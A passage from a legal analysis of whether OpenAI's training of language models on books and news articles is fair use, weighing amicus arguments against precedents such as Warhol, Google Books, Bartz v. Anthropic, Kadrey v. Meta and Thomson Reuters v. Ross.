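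CCIA argues more persuasively that a company wanting to supply people with the same novels would build an ordinary database, which is far simpler and cheaper than a language model. This makes it unlikely that developers train models to distribute existing books, but it doesn't answer the complaint that they train models to write new ones.

The authors try to prove that complaint with evidence of OpenAI's intent. They rely on a footnote in *Kadrey*, where the judge wrote that the first factor would favor authors if a company designed its model to create works that compete with theirs. The Authors Guild quotes OpenAI employees who described the models as "very very good at writing stories". OpenAI responds with research papers and testimony that its goal was to model the patterns of language.

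Both sides may be relying too much on evidence of what employees intended. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court called fair use an objective inquiry into what someone does with a work, not into the person's subjective intent. One employee's wish to have a model finish George R.R. Martin's series matters little unless OpenAI built or promoted the models for that kind of work. Testimony that the engineers cared only about linguistic patterns has the same weakness. Records of what people use the models to write would be better evidence for either side.

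### Copying that nobody reads

Sag starts from the premise that copyright protects an author's expression as people experience it. In *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*, Sag (2009) gave the name "nonexpressive use" to copying that does not communicate the author's original expression to the public, and argued that such copying should not generally infringe copyright. For example, a search engine copies web pages to index them, and a plagiarism detector copies essays to compare them. In *Non-Expressive Use*, Sag sums up the idea as machines that read "for us, rather than to us".

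In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) applies to OpenAI the principle that technical copying does not supersede the original if it communicates none of the author's original expression to a new audience. He argues that such copying is fair use unless it causes significant market harm. If OpenAI's computers process a novel but no reader receives its sentences, OpenAI has not given anyone what the novelist offers readers.

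Sag, like the Alliance, looks at what the models write. He says in one heading that courts should measure transformativeness by "outputs under realistic conditions". But he asks whether a model repeats the expression in the works it copied, while the Alliance asks whether it writes the same kind of work.

The Copyright Alliance disputes the idea that training extracts only unprotected information. In the Kadrey brief, it argued that expression includes an author's choice of words, how they form a sentence, and how each sentence relates to the others. The Authors Guild adds that better prose in the training data produces better prose in the output, and quotes an OpenAI engineer who said that the dataset and "nothing else" determines what a model generates. This is a difficulty for OpenAI, whose models probably do write better because they trained on good writing.

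But benefiting from an author's expression is different from passing it on, as the government's example of Joan Didion and Hemingway is meant to show. The comparison is limited because a writer can learn just by reading, while OpenAI had to make copies. OpenAI therefore needs a fair use defense, which most writers don't. Having to make copies does not show that OpenAI made them to replace the originals.

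Sag's account also has a weakness. He says that *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which held that training on books was highly transformative, applied a rule that had guided courts for two decades. But the earlier cases involved tools such as search engines and plagiarism detectors, which don't write web pages or essays of their own. Applying the rule to a machine that can write novels extends it, even if that turns out to be right.

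The facts of *Warhol* fit Sag's account better than the Alliance's. *Orange Prince* showed magazine readers Goldsmith's expression. Warhol had cropped, flattened, traced and colored her photograph but otherwise left it unaltered, and she recognized it when she saw the cover. At the Supreme Court, the Foundation no longer disputed that the two works were substantially similar. The justices therefore had no reason to consider copying that shows the public nothing of the original.

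Some of the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Warhol* helps the Alliance. The Court said that the first factor relates to the problem of substitution, and that a use with the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it. A reader might buy an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one even if the two do not share a sentence. *Warhol* did not decide whether copyright law should count that kind of replacement, which is the subject of the dispute over market dilution.

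### One article and three questions

Suppose OpenAI trained a model on a local newspaper's 2017 article about a dam failure in its county. A user later asks ChatGPT what caused the Johnstown Flood, which killed more than 2,000 people in Pennsylvania in 1889. ChatGPT answers that a poorly maintained dam gave way after heavy rain. The answer repeats none of the article's sentences. The article may have helped slightly, but according to OpenAI, a model learns common facts and patterns from hundreds of thousands of examples, so one article would normally have very little influence.

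As the Alliance describes them, the article and the answer have the same purpose because both inform readers about an event. The service is commercial, so OpenAI needs a justification for using the article, and it can't claim that it needed this article to explain a flood in 1889. The first factor therefore weighs against fair use.

As Sag describes training, the reporter's sentences have not reached a new audience. Anyone who wants to know about the 2017 failure still has to find the article or another account of it. On this view, the first fair use factor favors OpenAI.

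*Warhol* supports Sag's description in this case. Portraits of Prince and Madonna can both illustrate magazines, but an editor planning a tribute to Prince can't use the one of Madonna. Similarly, an answer about Johnstown can't replace a report on a different dam. The result is less clear if the user asks about the 2017 failure instead.

| What ChatGPT writes | On the Alliance's description | On Sag's description |
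|---|---|---|
| An answer about Johnstown | Same purpose, because both inform readers | Different purpose, because nobody receives the article's expression |
| The facts of the 2017 failure in new words | Same purpose, and now the same event | Different purpose, because the facts are free for anyone to restate |
| Long passages from the article | Same purpose | Same purpose, because the reporter's expression reaches a new reader |

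The middle case is the hardest. Some readers will no longer need the article, so the answer looks like a substitute for it, but a rival newspaper could restate the same facts without permission. The two descriptions match in the last case, which is the least typical.

OpenAI copied the article for training before anyone asked these questions. The same training also lets ChatGPT write computer code and translate letters. Under the Alliance's approach, a court would have to decide which of these uses is the ultimate purpose, and *Warhol* gives little guidance because it concerned a single sale. The Court did say that a difference in purpose is a matter of degree, which suggests looking at the mix of uses a model has. A general-purpose chatbot would then be easier to defend than a model built mainly to summarize the news, even if both were trained on the same article.

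### Profit and necessity

In the Kadrey brief, the Copyright Alliance called Llama part of a commercial venture designed to attract users and strengthen Meta's market position. It said this commercial purpose should offset any transformative purpose "in whole or in part". OpenAI replies that many fair uses are commercial. It cites *Swatch v. Bloomberg*, where the Second Circuit found fair use even though Bloomberg distributed the copied material to paying subscribers. Sag goes further and calls the commercial nature of highly transformative uses "essentially irrelevant in these cases".

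Sag's heading is hard to reconcile with *Warhol*, where the Court said that commercial character is relevant and that judges must weigh it against the difference in purpose. The Alliance's phrase "in whole" also goes too far if the purposes differ greatly, because the Court recognized that a transformative purpose can outweigh a commercial one. Commercial character should therefore matter most if Stein thinks the purposes are fairly close.

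OpenAI also argues that it did not directly exploit any one book for profit because each was an "infinitesimal" part of its training data. This argument considers the books individually, but OpenAI considers them together when it explains why it needed them. The plaintiff authors do the reverse, treating books in general as commercially valuable but their own as unnecessary. Stein should consider the books the same way, individually or together, when he decides whether OpenAI exploited them for profit and whether it needed them.

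The Alliance then argues that AI companies have not justified their claimed need to copy so much or to ignore the licenses that owners offered. The availability of licenses does not show that the copying was unnecessary, because a developer who buys a license still has to copy the book to train on it. The license affects whether the owner gets paid, which matters mainly under the fourth factor.

The Authors Guild argues this more fully. It quotes a footnote in *Warhol* requiring a copier to have a better reason than "I can make it better". It compares OpenAI to a magazine that claims it needed Goldsmith's photograph because it had pages about Prince to fill. It also points out that the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Stein, said in *Romanova v. Amilus* that every fair use claim needs a justification, not only claims involving parody.

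The Supreme Court, however, recognized both a broad and a narrow justification for copying. Under the broad one, a distinct purpose justifies copying if it advances science and the arts without reducing the incentive to create. Under the narrow one, copying is justified if the new purpose reasonably requires it, as a parody does. The Court called the narrow justification "particularly relevant" if the two purposes are very similar or if the new work, widely circulated, might replace the original.

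Necessity therefore matters less if Stein accepts OpenAI's description of the purpose and sees little risk of substitution. If he accepts the Alliance's description, OpenAI will struggle to justify its copying. 2 Live Crew could not parody "Oh, Pretty Woman" without using some of it, and Google could not make a book searchable without scanning it. OpenAI may have needed a huge amount of text, but it has no comparable reason for choosing any particular novel.

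### What a transformative purpose would settle

The Alliance also argues that even if Stein finds training transformative, that finding does not decide the case. It called transformativeness "merely one subfactor" within the first of the four fair use factors. That is correct, and in *Warhol* the Court described the first factor as just one part of a larger analysis. The same rule also helps OpenAI, which could lose on the first factor and still win on fair use.

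A transformative purpose tends to affect the other factors. In *Campbell*, the Court said that the more transformative a new work is, the less its commercial character matters, and that how much someone may copy depends on the purpose of the use. A work with a very different purpose is also less likely to replace the original in the market.

The lower court rulings in *Warhol* show how much can depend on whether a court finds a use transformative. The trial judge found Warhol's pictures transformative. Partly for that reason, he gave little weight to the creative and unpublished nature of Goldsmith's photograph, and he ruled for the Foundation. The Second Circuit found that the pictures were not transformative and held that all four factors favored Goldsmith. The Supreme Court then reviewed only the first factor, so it did not say how much a transformative purpose should influence the other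 three.

The fallback argument may be more useful to the Alliance, which only needs Stein to deny OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions. He could agree that training is highly transformative and still find that the evidence of market harm has to go to trial.

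## Whether older technology rulings support AI training

OpenAI and Microsoft defend training by citing rulings that let companies copy entire works to build search engines, plagiarism detectors and compatible software. The Alliance argues that the Supreme Court undermined many of these rulings when it narrowed the meaning of transformative use in *Warhol*, and that in any case their facts differ from those of AI training. The Kadrey brief makes both arguments in detail. In Judge Stein's court, the second argument is much stronger than the first, though it works better against some rulings than others.

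### Whether *Warhol* undermined the older rulings

In the Kadrey brief, the Copyright Alliance wrote that *Warhol* "dramatically changed the landscape" of fair use. It said that between *Campbell* in 1994 and *Warhol* in 2023, courts called too many uses transformative and let that finding decide the case. It said six rulings from those years no longer reflect the law: *Authors Guild v. Google* (usually called *Google Books*), *HathiTrust*, *iParadigms*, *Arriba*, *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* and *Sony v. Connectix*.

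Its best-known evidence is *Making Sense of Fair Use* (2011), by the law professor Neil Netanel. He collected the reported federal opinions from 2006 through 2010 that made substantial use of the four factors, a total of 79 opinions from 68 cases. According to the Alliance, he found that defendants won every case in which the court called the use transformative.

Netanel did report a figure of 100 percent, but for a smaller group. He counted only trial court rulings that no higher court had reversed, and only preliminary injunctions, trials before a judge and cases where both sides had sought summary judgment. He left out motions that only one side had filed, because those tend to be clearer cases. His percentages imply 24 rulings, of which 12 found a transformative use, and defendants won all 12. Netanel cautioned that with so little data, the broader trend he described might be statistical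 noise. He also found at best a weak connection in the appeals courts, where defendants won half of the comparable rulings in those years. All six rulings on the Alliance's list come from appeals courts.

A later study helps the Alliance more. In *An Empirical Study of Transformative Use in Copyright Law* (2019), Jiarui Liu examined all 260 reported decisions on transformative use through January 1, 2017, and coded each on 83 variables. Of the dispositive decisions that found a transformative use, 94 percent also found fair use. Liu also found that courts tended to let transformative use override everything else, excusing commercial motives, allowing complete copying and disregarding market harm even where a working market for the use existed. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of reasoning in *Warhol*. Clark Asay's *Empirically Assessing Copyright Law* (2022) similarly reports that in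 417 opinions from 1991 to 2017, the side that won on transformative use usually won the case.

None of these studies can show that a finding of transformative use caused the result. Netanel discusses Sag's suspicion that judges first decide a use is fair and then call it transformative. If Sag is right, many of the older cases would have come out the same way under a stricter definition. Market harm, the fourth factor, also predicts the outcome at least as well. In Barton Beebe's study of opinions from 1978 to 2005, which Netanel summarizes, 141 opinions held that this factor weighed against fair use, and 140 of those rejected the defense. When Beebe extended the study through 2019, the first and fourth factors still drove the results. Nearly all the uses that courts called transformative and fair must therefore have passed the market test too, at least on paper. Liu's findings suggest that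 some courts applied that test loosely, but finding out whether a particular court did requires reading its ruling.

The Alliance knew of only one appeals court ruling between 2010 and 2023 that found a use transformative but not fair, the Second Circuit's decision in *Fox News Network v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and sold subscribers a service for searching the recordings and watching clips of up to ten minutes. The court found the clip service somewhat transformative because it let people find the few minutes they needed. It still ruled for Fox because subscribers could watch nearly everything they wanted from Fox's broadcasts while Fox received nothing.

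*TVEyes* supports the Alliance's fallback argument that Stein can find training transformative and still deny the motions, but it weakens the claim that *Warhol* fundamentally changed fair use analysis. The Second Circuit, whose precedents bind Stein, decided *TVEyes* five years before the Supreme Court decided *Warhol*. It also ruled against the Warhol Foundation in the decision that the Supreme Court upheld. The Second Circuit was therefore already treating a transformative purpose as only part of the analysis.

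### *Google Books* after *Warhol*

Stein has to follow *Google Books* because neither the Supreme Court nor the Second Circuit has overturned it. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court quoted the decision with approval to explain why a distinct purpose can justify copying, so the justices probably did not think their rule had undone it.

The reasoning in *Google Books* also fits *Warhol* well. Its author, Judge Pierre Leval, had proposed the idea of transformative use in a 1990 article. In the opinion, he described the word *transformative* as "a suggestive symbol for a complex thought" and said that adapting a novel into a film changes the novel but does not give the film the kind of purpose that favors fair use. The Supreme Court later raised the same concern in *Warhol*, that too broad a definition of transformative use would override an owner's right to adaptations. Leval also examined all four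 fair use factors in *Google Books*, including market harm. The Alliance cites three law professors who say that cases that "boil fair use analysis down" to transformativeness are no longer good law. They may be right about some cases, but *Google Books* did not reduce the analysis to transformativeness.

The Second Circuit applied *Google Books* again in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, scanned printed books and lent the scans to readers for free, normally one digital loan at a time for each printed copy in storage. Four publishers sued over 127 books, and the court held that the lending was not fair use. It rejected the Archive's comparison of itself to Google because Google had given people information about books, while the Archive gave them the books to read. The court still treated *Google Books* as good law more than a year after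 *Warhol*.

Both sides can use *Hachette*. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT does not lend books. The authors can point out that the Second Circuit found market harm even though the Archive's experts had studied sales and reported no harm. But market harm is harder to infer from a chatbot that rarely reproduces more than a few lines than from free copies of complete books, which are obvious replacements for paid ones.

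In *Chapter 12* of a copyright casebook, Holman describes the effect of the Supreme Court's recent rulings more cautiously than the Alliance does, saying they have shifted the landscape "somewhat". That is a fair description of what happened to *Google Books*. OpenAI can still rely on the case, but since *Warhol* it has to show that its purpose is different, and cannot just point to a useful new technology.

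### Six rulings and their facts

The Alliance's argument is stronger when it compares the facts. The companies in these cases copied different things and gave the public different products.

| Ruling | What the company copied | What the public received | Binding on Stein? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Google Books* (Second Circuit, 2015) | More than 20 million library books | Search results and short snippets | Yes |
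| *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (Ninth Circuit, 2003) | Photographs from websites | Thumbnails with links | No |
| *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (Ninth Circuit, 2007) | Photographs, some of which other sites had posted without permission | Thumbnails with links | No |
| *Google v. Oracle* (Supreme Court, 2021) | About 11,500 lines of Java code | Android phone software that included those lines | Yes |
| *Sega v. Accolade* (Ninth Circuit, 1992) | The code of three video games | New games for Sega's console | No |
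| *Sony v. Connectix* (Ninth Circuit, 2000) | The PlayStation's built-in software | A program for playing PlayStation games on a computer | No |

The Alliance wrote its Kadrey brief for a judge in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings are binding and the Second Circuit's are only persuasive. The reverse is true in Manhattan, so the Second Circuit's *Google Books* ruling matters more there, and the Ninth Circuit's image search and video game rulings matter less.

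### Google's library scans

Google scanned books that research libraries lent it and made their full text searchable. A search for a word showed which books contained it, how often it appeared, and up to three snippets from each book, each about an eighth of a page. Google permanently hid parts of every book and showed no snippets from cookbooks or dictionaries, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted. The Second Circuit held that the search tool was highly transformative and that the snippets did not compete with the books. After a long effort, researchers for the authors suing Google had collected only about 16 percent of a book, in scattered pieces.

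The Alliance distinguishes the Google Books case in four ways and says any one of them would probably be enough. The most important difference is purpose. Google's tool helped readers find books, while the Kadrey brief says Llama "cannibalizes" books so that its users can produce "the same type of works".

This is a real difference, because Google's tool did not write anything. How much it matters depends on how often people use ChatGPT to write the kind of stories they would otherwise have bought, and that is disputed.

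OpenAI has a better reply on the narrower question of how much of the books reaches the public. Google displayed authors' exact words on purpose, while OpenAI tries to prevent its models from doing so. The longest passage that the authors' expert obtained was about 0.6 percent of *A Game of Thrones*. That figure is not strictly comparable with Google's 16 percent, which adds up many snippets, but it is still hard to argue from it that ChatGPT gives readers more of the original text than Google did. The news publishers can make that argument more strongly than the novelists because they have more evidence of copied text.

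The Alliance also says that Google used only the information in the books, while AI developers use the expression as well. This argument is less convincing. Google kept a complete copy of every book and searched the author's exact words, which the tool needed to find phrases. It also let researchers chart how often words and phrases had appeared in books over the centuries, and the Second Circuit counted this kind of text analysis in Google's favor. In *Google Books*, the information was what the public received. If the Alliance means that developers copy complete works, with all their expression, Google also did that.

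The Alliance has a stronger point if it means that good prose in the training data improves the output. An index works equally well on a badly written book, so Google did not benefit from the quality of the prose. Stein could treat this difference as a reason to hesitate before extending *Google Books* to AI training, even if no sentence from any novel appears in the output.

The third difference is the source of the copies. Google scanned printed books that belonged to libraries, while Meta, according to the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, took books from pirate websites. The difference also applies to at least GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained on books from LibGen, but its legal importance is unclear. Leval did not give lawful sourcing as a reason for his decision. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in the case about Mosaic's models,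 argues that a download made for a transformative use has the same purpose as that use. It quotes the *Kadrey* judge, who said that calling a download piracy "begs the question" because a court still has to decide whether it was fair use.

Finally, the Alliance says the Second Circuit found no market for licensing books to search engines, whereas publishers now sell licenses for AI training. It calls this perhaps the most important difference. But this oversimplifies the ruling. The plaintiffs in *Google Books* had pointed to existing and proposed licenses for digitized books. Leval answered that those licenses covered very different uses, and that copyright gave authors no exclusive right to supply the kind of information about their books that Google supplied. He was partly deciding the scope of copyright, so new licensing deals alone do not distinguish the case. The Alliance also needs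 to show that copyright owners have a right to control the use of their works for AI training.

Leval said that *Google Books* "tests the boundaries of fair use", a phrase the Alliance quotes more than once. The Second Circuit repeated it in *TVEyes* and held that TVEyes had gone past those boundaries. OpenAI therefore can't assume that courts will expand fair use beyond *Google Books*. But TVEyes went too far by showing people the broadcasts themselves, and OpenAI says its models almost never do the equivalent.

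### Thumbnails in image search

Like *Arriba*, *Perfect 10* concerned an image search engine whose thumbnails linked to the pages where it had found the pictures. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the search engines in both cases, against a photographer who sold scenes of the American West in *Arriba* and a company that sold subscriptions to nude photographs in *Perfect 10*. It did so because a thumbnail helped people find a picture but was too small to enjoy as they would the original. In *Perfect 10* the court said a search engine turns an image into a "pointer" to a source of information.

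The Alliance answers that Llama, unlike a search engine, does not point users to sources. This distinction is strong for ordinary answers, since someone who asks ChatGPT for a ghost story gets a story without a list of the ghost stories it learned from. The distinction is weaker for OpenAI's Browse feature, which gives links. The search engine cases are directly relevant to that feature, although the publishers can argue that an answer in full sentences leaves readers with less reason to click than a blurry thumbnail does.

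The Alliance also argues that AI output may "supplant the need for the original", which the thumbnails did not do. It calls this "certainly possible, and in many cases, likely", but the Kadrey brief contains no measurements. The Ninth Circuit expected more than a possibility in *Perfect 10*. The company sold small pictures for mobile phones, which Google's free thumbnails could have replaced, but the court called the harm hypothetical because nobody showed that people had downloaded thumbnails to use on their phones. By that standard, OpenAI's sales studies should carry considerable weight unless the authors have comparable evidence.

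A search function does not always make copying fair use. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the real estate company Zillow had made full-size photographs of homes searchable on a home design website. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not fair use, because people looked at the photographs there for much the same reason as anywhere else. The case supports the Alliance's view that what users receive matters more than the technology behind it, but it also shows the limits of that view, because Zillow's users received the photographs themselves.

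### Google's use of Java code

When Google built Android, it wanted programmers who already knew the Java language to be able to write apps for phones. It wrote most of the software itself but copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code", about 0.4 percent of the Java interface, which name and organize the tasks that programmers can call on. The Supreme Court voted six to two that the copying was fair use. Google had taken only what it needed to let programmers apply their existing skills to a new kind of device.

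The Alliance replies that code, unlike novels, is functional. This is one of its best distinctions because it depends on the copied work rather than on disputed evidence about output. The Court said that computer programs differ from books and films because they almost always serve functional purposes, and that declaring code was further from the core of copyright than most programs. The amounts copied also differ greatly, since OpenAI copied whole books.

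But the Alliance goes too far when it says the Court "expressly limited" *Google v. Oracle* to declaring code, so that it cannot apply elsewhere. In the passage the Alliance cites, the Court said only that it was not overturning or modifying its earlier fair use cases, which does not limit the new decision to declaring code. The Court later discussed *Google v. Oracle* at several points in *Warhol*, a case about a photograph. The Alliance also quotes the federal government, which told the Court in *Warhol* that the Warhol Foundation's reliance on the Google case was "misplaced" because that decision depended mainly on the functional nature of the code. The government now supports OpenAI, though the two positions do not necessarily conflict.

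OpenAI can still cite the decision for the general principle that helping other people create favors fair use. The Court also held that judges decide whether a use is fair once the underlying facts are settled, so Stein can more easily rule without a jury if the important facts are undisputed. But the outcome depended so heavily on the nature of the code that the decision is of little help in judging the use of novels or newspaper articles.

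### Reverse engineering

Microsoft relies most on *Sega* and *Connectix*. In *Sega*, the game company Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console, but Sega did not publish the technical requirements. Accolade copied the code of three Sega games, translated it into a form engineers could read, and worked out what a cartridge had to do for the console to accept it. It then wrote its own games. Connectix repeatedly copied the built-in software of Sony's PlayStation while developing a program that imitated the console on a computer. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. The Ninth Circuit held in both cases that the intermediate copying was fair use.

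These cases resemble training in an important way, because the companies copied protected works to learn something unprotected and then sold new products. But the Alliance has two strong arguments for distinguishing them from training. First, the works were computer programs, to which the Ninth Circuit gave less protection than "more traditional literary works". Second, the copying was necessary because the engineers had no other way to reach the functional parts of the code.

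Microsoft claims that OpenAI reverse engineered language, but it is hard to show that the copying was necessary. In Sega v. Accolade, Accolade could learn how to make a Genesis accept a cartridge only from Sega's own code. No single novel holds the rules of English, so the comparison works only if Judge Stein considers the training data as a whole.

*Warhol* makes necessity more important for *Connectix* in particular. Connectix's program did much the same job as Sony's console, and the Ninth Circuit called it only "modestly transformative". If a court decided the case today, Connectix would probably have to rely on its need to copy Sony's software to make a compatible product. The Alliance's argument about *Warhol* is therefore more persuasive for *Connectix* than for *Google Books*. It doesn't apply to *Sega* in the same way, because the Ninth Circuit decided that case two years before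 *Campbell* made transformative use the central question.

A court has already refused to apply the reverse engineering cases to AI. Ross Intelligence, a startup, trained a legal search engine with questions based on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points. Ross argued that its system had converted the headnotes into numerical data and never showed them to users. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected this argument in February 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*. The Alliance quotes his reasons at length in the Kadrey brief. He wrote that the earlier cases were about computer code, and that Ross, unlike Accolade and Connectix, had not needed to copy to innovate.

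Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, finds it puzzling that Bibas did not call the use transformative after acknowledging that Ross's product showed users judicial opinions and not the headnotes. He also faults Bibas for not considering *Google Books*, *HathiTrust* or *iParadigms*. This is a good criticism, because those cases concerned books and student essays, which shows that courts have not limited fair use for intermediate copying to computer code. Netanel also found that from 1995 to 2010, courts upheld intermediate copying as fair use to a statistically significant degree.

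The Third Circuit nevertheless upheld the ruling against Ross in September 2026. MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* reports that at the June argument, Judge Emil Bove noted that Ross already had the judicial opinions behind the headnotes and had chosen not to work from them. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with their owner. The decision does not bind Stein, and few novelists face a competitor as direct as Ross was to Westlaw.

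*Sega* and *Connectix* help OpenAI and Microsoft in one respect, because both copiers used what they learned to compete. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, and the Ninth Circuit saw the increase in independently written games as a benefit that copyright law should encourage. Connectix's program could replace a PlayStation, and the court said Sony's copyright did not give it a monopoly on devices that play its games. This reasoning is the best answer in the older cases to the complaint that AI models produce works that compete with the ones they trained on. The Alliance's Kadrey brief focuses on the functional code and does not address this reasoning.

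Even so, OpenAI has to combine precedents to cover everything it did. Google copied whole books but did not produce new ones. Accolade and Connectix made competing products, but they did so using what they had learned by copying software.

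## The first court rulings on AI training

Besides cases about search engines and video games, OpenAI can cite two rulings on AI training. In June 2025, two California judges held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use. The Alliance's October brief calls reliance on these rulings "misplaced". It also cites the Third Circuit's September 2026 ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, which went the other way.

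None of the three rulings binds Judge Stein. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* come from trial judges, whose rulings do not bind other judges even in the same courthouse. The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not in New York, where Stein sits. He will follow the rulings only as far as he finds their reasoning persuasive.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

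The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded millions of others from shadow libraries. It kept all of them in a central digital library, from which it took training data. The company then asked for summary judgment on fair use.

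Judge William Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, that the training was fair use but that keeping pirated books in the library was not. He called the training "quintessentially transformative", according to Husch Blackwell's *Recent Decisions Clarify Fair Use Doctrine in AI Context*. He compared Claude to an aspiring writer who studies books in order to write something different. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims.

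The law firm Baker Botts' *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) goes through Alsup's reasoning factor by factor. The second factor favored the authors because their books are creative, but he did not think this decided the case when the purpose was so transformative. On the third factor, he found it "especially reasonable" for Anthropic to copy whole books, because it wanted high-quality writing to train on. On the fourth, he found that training had not produced infringing substitutes for the books.

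The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out that the authors had not claimed that Claude's answers to users were substantially similar to their books. Alsup assumed for the purposes of the motion that the models had memorized the books, but Anthropic had software that kept infringing text from reaching users. He said the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed.

OpenAI can use the first half of this reasoning. If training is fair use even when a model has memorized the books, laboratory tests that extract passages from GPT-4 do not by themselves show that its training was unfair. But the ruling helps OpenAI less with passages that reached real users, and both the authors and the newspapers say some did.

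### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta over its Llama models. Both sides moved for summary judgment on the training claim. On June 25, 2025, two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria granted Meta's motion and denied the authors'.

Chhabria also found the use highly transformative. He reasoned that people read the authors' books for entertainment or education, while Meta copied them to build a tool for many tasks, such as editing an email, translating a passage or writing a skit. He said this difference in purpose meant the authors had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They had no evidence of such harm. Tests designed to extract their text had never obtained more than about 50 words from any of the books.

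Chhabria emphasized the limits of his ruling. It affected only these thirteen authors because the case was not a class action. He wrote that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, only that the authors had made the wrong arguments and had not gathered evidence for the right one, which he thought was market dilution. He also thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases. In *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, the law firm Fenwick calls his discussion of market dilution a "roadmap" for other authors.

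*Kadrey* is therefore an unusual precedent for a defendant to rely on. OpenAI can cite the result and Chhabria's holding about purpose, but the authors can cite most of what he said about future cases. The opinion is also awkward for the Alliance, which argued mainly in its earlier brief in that case that Llama's purpose was not transformative. Chhabria rejected that argument at the start of the part of his opinion that helps the Alliance most.

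### The Alliance's case against the two rulings

The Alliance wrote its Kadrey brief before either judge ruled, but several arguments in it apply directly to what they later said.

The brief called words such as "learning" euphemisms for copying, which is a fair objection to Alsup's comparison between Claude and an aspiring writer. Alsup extended that comparison to competition, writing that the plaintiffs might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria criticized this in his own opinion, saying that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time.

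In *Training on Trial*, the copyright attorney Bruni makes a related objection, that treating training like human reading distracts from the legally relevant act of making copies. The comparison is the weakest part of *Bartz*, but OpenAI does not need it. Chhabria rejected it and still found training highly transformative, and Stein could do the same.

The Alliance's main argument about purpose, that courts should look past training to the text the finished model writes, is harder to use against these rulings because both judges considered what the models were for. One of Chhabria's examples was writing a skit, so he understood that Llama can produce entertainment. He gave more weight to the range of things Llama does than to its ability to do some of the same things as a book. The Alliance can argue that he described the purpose too generously, but it can't fairly claim he ignored the outputs.

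The brief makes a better point about Alsup's reason for allowing Anthropic to copy whole books. Alsup accepted that Anthropic wanted good writing in particular, and he took this as showing that the copying suited its purpose. But the same fact weakens a developer's claim that it used books only for their unprotected patterns and facts.

The Alliance's warning against letting a transformative purpose decide the whole case has some force against *Bartz*, because the purpose of the training also influenced how Alsup treated the second and third factors. But *Campbell* allows a judge to consider the purpose when deciding how much copying is reasonable, so Alsup did nothing improper.

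The criticism fits *Kadrey* poorly. Chhabria treated market harm as the most important question and said that a transformative purpose would often not be enough. But his requirement that the plaintiffs win decisively on the fourth factor is still open to challenge, because Meta had the burden of proving fair use. He reasoned that Meta had offered evidence of no harm and the plaintiffs had not answered it with their own. Summary judgment normally works that way, but winning decisively takes more than answering the other side's evidence, and Stein need not adopt that standard.

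Bruni offers a more basic reason for caution. In most earlier technology cases, a transformative use served a different market from the original. Google's search tool, for example, did not compete with the books it searched. A language model can be transformative and still write things that people read in place of existing books. If she is right, a finding that training is transformative is weaker evidence about market harm than it was in *Google Books*, and a judge has to examine the market separately. The Alliance can make this argument without showing that Alsup and Chhabria were wrong about purpose.

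### A different record in New York

The Alliance's most practical option, and a strong one, is to argue that the evidence before Stein is different, without disputing the law in either ruling.

In *Kadrey*, nobody could get Llama to produce more than about 50 words of an author's book. The longest passage extracted from OpenAI's models was 1,899 words. This comparison exaggerates how much the models differ for an ordinary book, because the two sets of tests were run differently and the longest OpenAI excerpts all came from one famous novel. Even so, Stein cannot apply Chhabria's finding to OpenAI's models without qualification.

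The claims also differ. Neither group of California authors claimed that the model's answers were substantially similar to their works. Stein has allowed the New York authors to pursue that claim, and the newspapers also complain about ChatGPT's output. Baker Botts says the two rulings leave open how competing outputs affect fair use.

OpenAI has a reasonable answer for the books, because its search of real conversations found few matches, most of them very short. If Stein gives more weight to ordinary users' experience than to laboratory tests, the New York record on books looks much more like the California records. For news articles, Stein has no earlier ruling to compare, so neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* shows how an AI company should fare against a publisher whose readers may want a quick answer to a factual question.

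### How Ross turned headnotes into training data

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* concerned a much narrower product, a search engine for lawyers. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto had the idea during an IBM competition and founded Ross to build it. A lawyer would type a question in ordinary language, and the program would return relevant passages from about ten million public-domain judicial opinions, without writing any text of its own.

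To train the program, Ross needed examples of legal questions matched with good and bad answers. It got them indirectly from Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters's editors keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, and clicking on one takes the reader to the passage it summarizes.

In the Third Circuit's opinion, Judge Montgomery-Reeves describes how this became training data. Suppose a court rules that a landlord who knows about a broken stair and ignores it must compensate a tenant who falls.

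1. A Westlaw editor writes a headnote stating the rule and links it to the passage where the court explains it.
2. LegalEase, a company that Ross hired, rewrites the headnote as a question, such as whether a landlord is liable for a broken stair that he knew about.
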